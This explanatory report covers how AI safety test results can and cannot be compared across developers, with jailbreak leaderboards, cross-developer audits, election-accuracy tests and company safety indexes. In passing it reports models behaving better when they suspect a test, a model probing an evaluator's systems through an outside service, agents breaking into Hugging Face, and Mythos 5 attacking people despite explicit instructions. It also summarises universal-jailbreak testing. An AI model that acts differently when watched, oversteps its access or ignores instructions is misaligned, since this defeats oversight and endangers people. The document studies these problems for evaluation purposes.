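Developers sometimes report that a model passed every test. If a model has no failures in 300 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that received a million harmful requests would answer about 10,000 of them.

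Suppose one developer's model fails none of 300 tests and a rival's fails 2 of the same tests. If the models were equally safe, two failures in total would both fall on the rival about a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the tests aren't independent. A developer might produce 300 tests by writing each of 30 requests in ten wordings. If all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are really only 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate of a model with no failures is almost 10%.

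Small samples are a particular problem in tests of AI agents, which may take many steps to complete a task. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. They put a "DO NOT ATTACK" section in the summary that the model used to resume its work, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). A rival with no attacks in 25 runs would have an upper bound of about 11%, so the runs would be weak evidence that the rival was safer. The three attacks do prove that Mythos 5 can ignore such an instruction. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, because a single example can prove that a problem exists without measuring how common it is.

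### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness undermines a comparison most when one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of situations they treat as real and 1% of those they suspect are tests. If one suspects a test in 20% of the test scenarios and the other in 90%, their measured misbehaviour rates will be 8.2% and 1.9%. In ordinary use, if neither suspected a test, both would misbehave 10% of the time.

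Researchers have found signs of this problem in current models. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often to trust the results. They also thought Opus 5.5 might have done better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or awareness of the test.

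Evaluation awareness also affects developers' claims about their rivals. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers", and reported in the same summary that the model had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words. To assess the comparison, a reader would need to know how often the other developers' models recognised the tests and how much that changed their behaviour.

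Nayan and colleagues measured how framing changes the rate at which models comply with harmful requests, using an AI judge to score the responses. Models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Models can therefore become more cautious when told that a situation is real, as well as when told that they will be graded. The effect of framing varied widely between models. A "hypothetical situation" framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one mid-sized model, Qwen2 7B. Most of the models in the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in frontier models.

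In their case study, Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning and it wrote less text while using tools, so the result doesn't show that it was unaware of being tested. Developers are difficult to compare when only one gives testers the model's reasoning.

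Making a test more realistic helps only up to a point. Souly and colleagues built a simulation that imitated a real coding assistant. They showed models one record from the simulation and one from real use, and asked which came from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models still found the sabotage scenarios easier to identify, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Even if the tools and messages look real, a model may become suspicious because the task offers such an obvious opportunity for sabotage.

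By December 2026, the institute had found a much higher rate of awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a tester who ran 300 scenarios would have only about 12 in which the model gave no sign of suspicion. Even if the model passed all 12, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 22%, and those 12 might also be unusual scenarios. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the post, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

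Souly and colleagues often saw models mention a possible test and then carry on as if the situation were real, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was pretending in 96% of cases. It also isn't comparable to the 43% in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which counts only transcripts where awareness affected a choice. On that measure, cheema gives 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, which suggests a rise within Anthropic's models. The difference between the case study's 17.1% and the institute's later 96% is not a reliable measure of the increase, because the scenarios differ and the counting methods may differ too.

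Awareness rates may not be enough to show whether two safety measurements can be compared, even if researchers measured both rates in the same way. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates awareness of safety tests from awareness of capability tests and shows that the overall rate can change while the part relevant to safety changes differently or not at all. Awareness may also be present without appearing in the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study internally distinguished tests from real use.

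Testers should therefore report behaviour separately for cases with and without signs that the model recognised the test, and use the same method for every model. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, but bad behaviour still matters. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a fault even when the model suspects a simulation, since the model may be wrong, as Mythos 5 was in July.

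### Leaked test questions and differences in capability

Leaked test questions can favour one model over another. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests that weren't in its training data. If 40% of a public test was in that data and the model has learned to refuse all of those requests, it will score 88%. An equally safe model that wasn't trained on any of the test will score 80%. Leaked questions may also make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.

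Outsiders can rarely rule out that a model was trained on the test questions, because developers disclose so little about their training data. Reuel and colleagues include this contamination among the items that evaluators should report, but the typical benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. The best check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and test both models on them. If one model's advantage disappears, it probably came from training on the original questions. A private test offers some protection, as long as the developer hasn't used it during training.

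A safety score can also depend heavily on a model's general capability. To refuse a disguised request for a weapon, a model has to work out what the request means, so a more capable model may score better even if its developer has done no additional safety work. On other tests, weaker models have the advantage. UK AISI described an incident in which a model was given a cybersecurity task that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A model without the skill to attempt this would have looked better behaved.

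If a model causes little harm because it lacks skill, the public still benefits, but the low rate of harm doesn't show that the safeguards work, and it may disappear in the developer's next model. To separate safety from capability, testers can check whether a model is safer than others of similar ability. They also have to check whether capability explains the difference in safety results. Nayan and colleagues scored how well models could tell tests from real use, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the score, while training models to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. Two models of the same size can therefore differ considerably in how well they recognise a test.

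### A checklist for comparing two results

Running the same test on both models meets several of these conditions, but it doesn't remove differences in judge error, evaluation awareness or leaked questions. A reader should reject the comparison if either of the first two conditions fails, unless the tester can recalculate the rates on a common basis from detailed records. If a later condition fails, or the tester hasn't reported whether it holds, the reader can treat the comparison as unproven or limit it to what happened in the test.

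1. Both tests use the same definition of a harmful result and draw their requests or scenarios from the same kind of real-world threat.
2. Both tests allow the same number of attempts and the same access, and the tester reports each model's settings and safeguards.
3. Someone has checked that complying with the test requests would actually be harmful.
4. The tester has measured the judge's false positives and missed cases separately for each model.
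5. The difference is larger than sampling error could easily explain, and any result of zero comes with an upper bound.
6. The tester has used the same method to measure each model's evaluation awareness, and the difference remains after taking it into account.
7. The difference also appears on questions that neither model could have seen in training.
8. A difference in general capability doesn't explain the result, if the claim is about safeguards or intentions.

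## Running the same test on models from different developers

Two developers' published figures usually come from different tests, so readers often can't compare them. Running the same test on both developers' models removes many of the differences in how the models were tested. A research nonprofit, two rival developers, the British and American governments and an election group have all done this. Each of their tests covers a few risks and leaves out some important models.

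### Designing a fair test

A tester should use the same requests, number of attempts, judge and definition of success for every model, and settle all of these before seeing any results. Anyone who checks answers by hand shouldn't know which model wrote them. The test dates also matter, because a developer can change its filters without changing the model's name.

The same number of attempts can cost more on one model than on another. Suppose each attempt at an attack has one chance in 2,000 of working on either of two models, and an attempt costs 1 cent on one and 5 cents on the other. An attacker with $100 can make 10,000 attempts on the cheaper model and has a 99% chance of at least one success. On the more expensive model, $100 pays for 2,000 attempts and the chance is 63%, although the safeguards are equally strong. Testers should give each model the same number of attempts to compare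 safeguards, and spend the same amount on each to find out what an attacker with little money could do.

Some settings on one developer's models have no exact equivalent on another's. "High" reasoning effort may mean a few seconds of work on one model and several minutes on another. Testers can use each model's default or its maximum, as long as they report which. Similarly, in tests of agents, instructions refined on one developer's models may suit those models best. Spending equal effort adapting the test to each model can be fairer than using identical wording.

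The tester also has to choose whether to test the bare model or the product. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its filters showed how much this choice can affect the results.

| What the tester uses | What it includes | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Only what the model learned in training | How the model behaves if the filters fail |
| Developer interface (API) | The model and any filters the developer applies to software customers | What an app builder or an attacker with a script gets |
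| Consumer app | The model, the app's filters, its standing instructions and tools such as web search | What an ordinary user gets |

Outsiders can rarely test a closed model without the developer's filters, because the developer controls them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually run without such filters on a tester's own computers.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published the most direct comparison of safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026). The researchers tested the flagship models of four developers through their APIs. They wrote 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Outside experts reviewed the more technical half.

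The team tried 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. To save money, they screened each attack on a small sample of requests and used the full set only for attacks that passed. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
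|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figure is an estimate of what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random attacks from FAR.AI's toolkit. It is roughly the cost of trying one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so $58 works out to between $3 and $4 per attack. Grok's figure for cyber requests alone was $24.

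These amounts aren't market prices, and they leave out the work of building the toolkit. An expert would also need far fewer tries, since 77% of the red-teamer's attacks worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because even when 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which they describe as particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the bound applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's method.

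FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims more than the technical report. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. By the report's definition, the attack only has to succeed in one field, and most of the random jailbreaks succeeded in only one. The expert's 500 attacks included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

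The announcement also describes the conditions as identical, which is nearly true. The team tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models. It screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and Grok and Gemini at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best.

The judge is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored every model's answers, including those from OpenAI's own models. The team checked it against 600 answers that people had labelled. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Those 600 answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from older models by the other three developers, so nobody has measured the judge's errors on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

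The missed successes matter because an attack needs a measured success rate of 75% to count as universal. If the errors are spread evenly, an attack that actually works on 85% of requests will appear to work on about 65%, so the team won't count it. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold. The team could therefore count zero universal attacks even if some attacks work on most requests.

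These weaknesses are too small to explain the gap between the two stronger models and the two weaker ones. The difference between Grok and Gemini is also larger than chance would easily produce. But the test can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected, because both scored zero. It also measures only whether a model helps people who deliberately misuse it, so it doesn't show which model is more likely to break rules on its own.

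### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They published separate reports that August, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters, so the tests came closer to comparing the bare models than the products. The models are now several generations old, but the exercise is still a useful example of how rivals can check each other's models.

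OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to reveal invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. Which behaviour is safer depends on the use. A doctor checking a dose would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone looking for film titles might not. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

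Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

Each company published results that favoured its rival, which makes the reports harder to dismiss as marketing. But each had developed its tests while working on its own models, and may already have trained those models out of the faults the tests detect. OpenAI warned that the results weren't an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better. Readers can at least check whether both companies' tests support the same conclusions, which they can't do for a one-sided claim such as Anthropic's 2026 statement that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models.

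### Government tests

Government testers can sometimes use models before release, or versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It didn't name the two models, so a buyer can't use the result to choose between developers. Anonymity may be one of the conditions of access, since a developer has less reason to volunteer if it might come last in a public ranking.

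The institute has named models in later work, such as its replays of the July 2026 incident involving Mythos 5. Those replays left out GPT-6 Astra, an important rival.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on.

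Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware and had presented the ordinary weaknesses of a model with less safety training as a security threat. The test's design could also explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers from downloaded files, without any filters that DeepSeek applies to its products, but outsiders can use closed models such as GPT-5 only through the developer's service, which may include filters. The fairest comparison for R1-0528 is therefore gpt-oss, which is also open-weight.

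CAISI's method suits someone who plans to download the model, or who worries that attackers will, because downloaded copies don't include DeepSeek's filters. It is less informative about DeepSeek's own app. The results are strong evidence that R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak, but they don't support a general conclusion about Chinese developers, because CAISI tested only one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless presented the evaluation as showing that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

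### When the ranking depends on the risk

A single test can suggest that one model is safer in general when it is only safer in the way tested. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit built at Shanghai AI Laboratory that runs more than 20 safety benchmarks in a standard way. For the most severe risks, the paper compares 14 models on nine dimensions, and no model came first on more than two. Kimi-K2-Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the higher-ranked models but came last on manipulation.

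An average score can hide a weakness on one dimension. A model that scores 95 on eight dimensions and 20 on manipulation averages about 87, slightly better than a model that scores 85 on all nine, but the second model would be a better choice for a chatbot that discusses politics. Rankings can also change with the type of input. When Zhang and colleagues added images to the tests, models at every level became less safe, and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew.

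FAR.AI's results look more consistent, with the same two models doing best in all five fields, but the tests in all five measure resistance to jailbreaks. Even on this one measure, progress in one field didn't extend to the others. Grok 4.5 had fewer universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 in biology but as many or more in every other field.

DeepSight's rankings also have weaknesses. The toolkit includes public benchmarks such as HarmBench, which developers may have used in training. It can also score answers with ProGuard, a specialised judge model, and any errors ProGuard makes would affect every benchmark that relies on it. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models too, so it isn't a wholly disinterested tester.

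### A dispute over voting information

A test of chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how a developer can challenge a comparison and how a tester can respond. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) announced the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The firm Dewey Digital tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode with common questions about 63 close races, taking the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

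In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four platforms averaged about 7%, assuming every platform supplied the same number of answers.

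Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The testers replied that their results on Claude's web interface were comparable.

Companies made the same objection in 2024, when the news outlet Proof News and a Princeton research group tested five chatbots. Nevada allows people to register on election day, but four of the five chatbots told voters that registration would close weeks earlier, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the test didn't reproduce what users of its chatbot see. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic planned to add its election safeguards to the Claude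 chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer version later.

The objection is relevant because many voters use the app. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. But results from the developer interface still matter, since other companies build products on it that voters may also use.

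The web results address the objection, but how strongly depends on how many questions the testers asked. If Claude answered 10 of 30 questions wrong on the web, the 95% interval for its error rate would be about 19% to 51%, but with 100 of 300 wrong, it would narrow to about 28% to 39%. The testers should also show that they used the same questions and scoring rules, and asked the questions at about the same time. If they did, the objection fails for Claude's own error rate.

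The ranking would still need a further check, because it compares finished consumer products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, with answers from Claude's developer interface. A chatbot that often declines to answer can also have few wrong answers and still be of little use to a voter. For the questions that the testers asked in two languages, 14% of the English voting answers and 32% of the Spanish ones were a refusal, an error or no answer. A fair table would therefore give the shares of right, wrong and missing answers for each platform.

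Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported in its *Election safeguards update* that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. It concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The test measured whether Claude searched, not whether its answers were correct. A model can search, find an old page and give last year's deadline, so Anthropic's figures could be true even if one answer in three was wrong.

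Another team's results can help show whether a weakness comes from the chatbot or from the way one group tested it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a separate study of accuracy, sources and language gaps in chatbots' answers to election questions. If two teams find the same chatbot weak using different questions and access, the weakness is less likely to come from a quirk of one interface.

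### What prevents comparison

Cybersecurity guardrails can prevent researchers from running the same test on models from different developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in four steps to see whether other models would behave the same way. Guardrails kept them from using the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models consistently. They couldn't run GPT-5.6 Sol on the last two steps, in which agents share ways of breaking in and then use them. Hugging Face had the same problem when it tried to analyse its own logs, so it used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

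The meaning of a blocked run depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether an attacker can misuse the product, the block is a success for the safeguards. If it measures what an agent does when it has the chance to break the rules, the block is missing data, because the filter stopped the run before the agent could choose. Counting blocked runs as good behaviour will overstate how well the most heavily filtered models behave, and dropping those runs may leave only the less protected models to compare. Testers should report blocked runs as a separate category.

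Developers can solve this by giving vetted researchers versions without the filters, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. But the developer then decides who may test its model and could turn away its harshest critics. Having an independent body approve researchers would reduce this risk.

Terms of use can discourage researchers from testing a model even when it would answer their prompts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argued that researchers who test safeguards in good faith risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and asked companies to promise to protect such work. Terms can also restrict rival developers. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it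 would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A rival that relies on this exception needs a clear definition of a safety test, because the same experiment could also help it improve its own model.

Independent testers can't always use the models they want to compare. Most have no access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and for over two weeks in June 2026 they couldn't use the public Fable 5 either. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported that the US government's order to suspend access covered only non-US citizens, but Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and released it publicly on July 9, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*.

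These restrictions help explain why FAR.AI needed two rounds of testing. It used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and added Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the July ranking is only indirect evidence about their current products. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, which suggests those two developers' protection can last from one release to the next. But newer models aren't necessarily better protected, since Grok 4.5 did worse overall than Grok 4.3 under random search.

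Even independent testers often use a developer's model to judge the answers. FAR.AI used an OpenAI model, and Slocum and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Since AI judges may favour answers from their own developer's models, testers should have another company's model rescore a sample and have people check some answers from every model tested. If the ranking stays the same, the choice of judge probably didn't determine it. Favouritism towards OpenAI couldn't easily explain FAR.AI's results, because Anthropic's model also finished with no universal jailbreaks.

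## Comparing companies with indexes and scorecards

A test shows how one model behaved when it was tested, but some decisions depend on the company that developed it. A buyer who signs a three-year contract will use models that don't exist yet, and a legislator may want to know whether anyone inside a company can stop an unsafe release. Company-level indexes are meant to inform such decisions by grading policies, research and past conduct alongside test results.

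### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly by how highly their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Until June 3, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people for reporting safety flaws. They also sent each company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record.

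A panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in six domains, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus moving the grade by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

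The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much a missing audit matters compared with, say, a good set of in-house tests. The domains count equally, however many indicators they contain. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety (preparing for AI that could escape human control) would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%.

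| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
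| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Changes in grade or rank can look more important than they are. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. OpenAI has since lost 0.03 points, which put it below the 2.3 boundary and lowered its grade to a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but only 0.07 points had separated them in December. The changes in their scores are more informative. Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52, though some of this may reflect changes in the grading, since the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions.

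The evidence is mostly public, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and they hold the bottom four places. Not answering counts against a company twice, because reviewers have less evidence and because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. The grades don't show how much of the gap between these four and the rest comes from worse safety practices and how much from a lack of information.

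### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Readers who think some domains matter more than others can recalculate the ranking from the letter grades. The top three companies keep their order under most weightings, because in every domain Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI could still come first if risk assessment had enough weight. Both companies got a C+ in that domain, but the institute reports that OpenAI scored higher. Scores within the C+ band can differ by up to 0.4. If OpenAI led by that much, the published totals imply that Anthropic led by an average of about 0.54 in the other five domains. Risk assessment would then need about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to catch up, and more if OpenAI's lead was smaller.

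Fourth place is less secure. Meta scores well above Z.ai overall, but Z.ai scored higher on current harms, with a C- (1.7) against Meta's D- (0.7). Let *w* be the share of the weight on current harms, with the other five domains splitting the rest equally.

- Meta averages (1.3 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) ÷ 5 = 1.12 in the other domains, so its overall score is 0.7*w* + 1.12(1 − *w*).
- Z.ai averages (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.34, so its overall score is 1.7*w* + 0.34(1 − *w*).

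The two scores are equal when *w* = 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44%. Above that, Z.ai scores higher than Meta. The published index gives current harms a weight of about 17%.

The 44% is approximate because the letter grades are always rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ although it is almost a B-, and xAI's 0.65 counts as an F although it is almost a D-. Z.ai's true lead on current harms could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 points. Combining that range with the published overall scores puts the crossover between about 38% and 49%. Rounding can also reverse the order of companies with nearly equal scores. Averaging the letters puts Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores.

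A buyer who cares mainly about harm from today's products might reasonably give that domain half the weight and rank Z.ai above Meta. But the two companies' grades rest on different evidence. The institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks, so Meta's D- must reflect other evidence. Reviewers mentioned that a New Mexico jury found Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, a verdict that cost the company $375 million. Z.ai did have benchmark results, including the highest average (0.94) on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses improper requests.

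Outsiders can't run the same calculation within a domain, because each reviewer chose the weights. Google DeepMind got a C for current harms and xAI got an F, although xAI's model matched Google's on three of the four benchmark sets and beat it on the other. Reviewers criticised xAI over its Grok chatbot's mass production of sexualised images, including images of minors. That is a good reason for a low grade, but someone who saw only the letter grades might wrongly conclude that Google's model did better on safety tests. Google's average on one of those sets, HELM Safety, appears to leave out a score of zero on a test of social bias. Including it would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.70.

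### Scoring what companies have promised in writing

SaferAI, a French nonprofit focused on risk management (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), rates a narrower body of evidence. Its researchers score only companies' safety frameworks, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it covers the practice in exemplary detail. A firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

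Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. These scores are for older documents. Anthropic's score, for example, is for its May 2025 policy. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy with a version that no longer promised to pause development unilaterally.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

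| Dimension | Median company | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The imaginary company would have G42's management risk committee and annual external audits, OpenAI's safety advisory group and board committee, and Anthropic's executive responsible for its safety policy. Each of these is in at least one real framework, so a company that calls such a commitment impossible would have to explain why a competitor was able to make it.

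Scores for risk analysis top out much lower than scores for governance. Risk analysis includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may have failed to adopt known governance methods, but that adequate methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a company could raise its governance score fairly quickly by copying others, while better risk analysis would require new research.

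The ceiling shows what companies have been willing to write down, which may be more than they can carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capability. Some of those companies may find strict promises easy to make because their models are less likely to trigger them. The highest of twelve scores is also more likely to be one where the researchers were too generous, so the true ceiling is probably somewhat lower. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which set the ceiling for risk committees. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

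Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind in the study, which is effectively a tie, but 0.69 points behind in the index. Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The index's panel also graded their safety frameworks similarly, giving Google a C and Meta a C-. Most of Google's advantage in the index comes from the other five domains, which SaferAI doesn't score.

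### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so businesses can run the models themselves and add whatever controls they need. The company also thinks it is risky for a few firms to decide privately what is safe for everyone, and it sees open models as a check on those firms' power because outsiders can scrutinise them.

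The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. The indicators on outside testing cover independent reviews, tests before release and rewards for finding flaws, so developers get little credit for letting anyone examine an open model after release. The user privacy indicator, however, favours open weights, because customers can keep their data on their own computers.

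These indicators can't explain Mistral's overall grade. Even if the panel had given Mistral the same current-harms grade as Z.ai, which also releases its best model's weights, Mistral's overall score would have risen by at most a third of a point, to about 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral also had no published safety framework, although it had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights.

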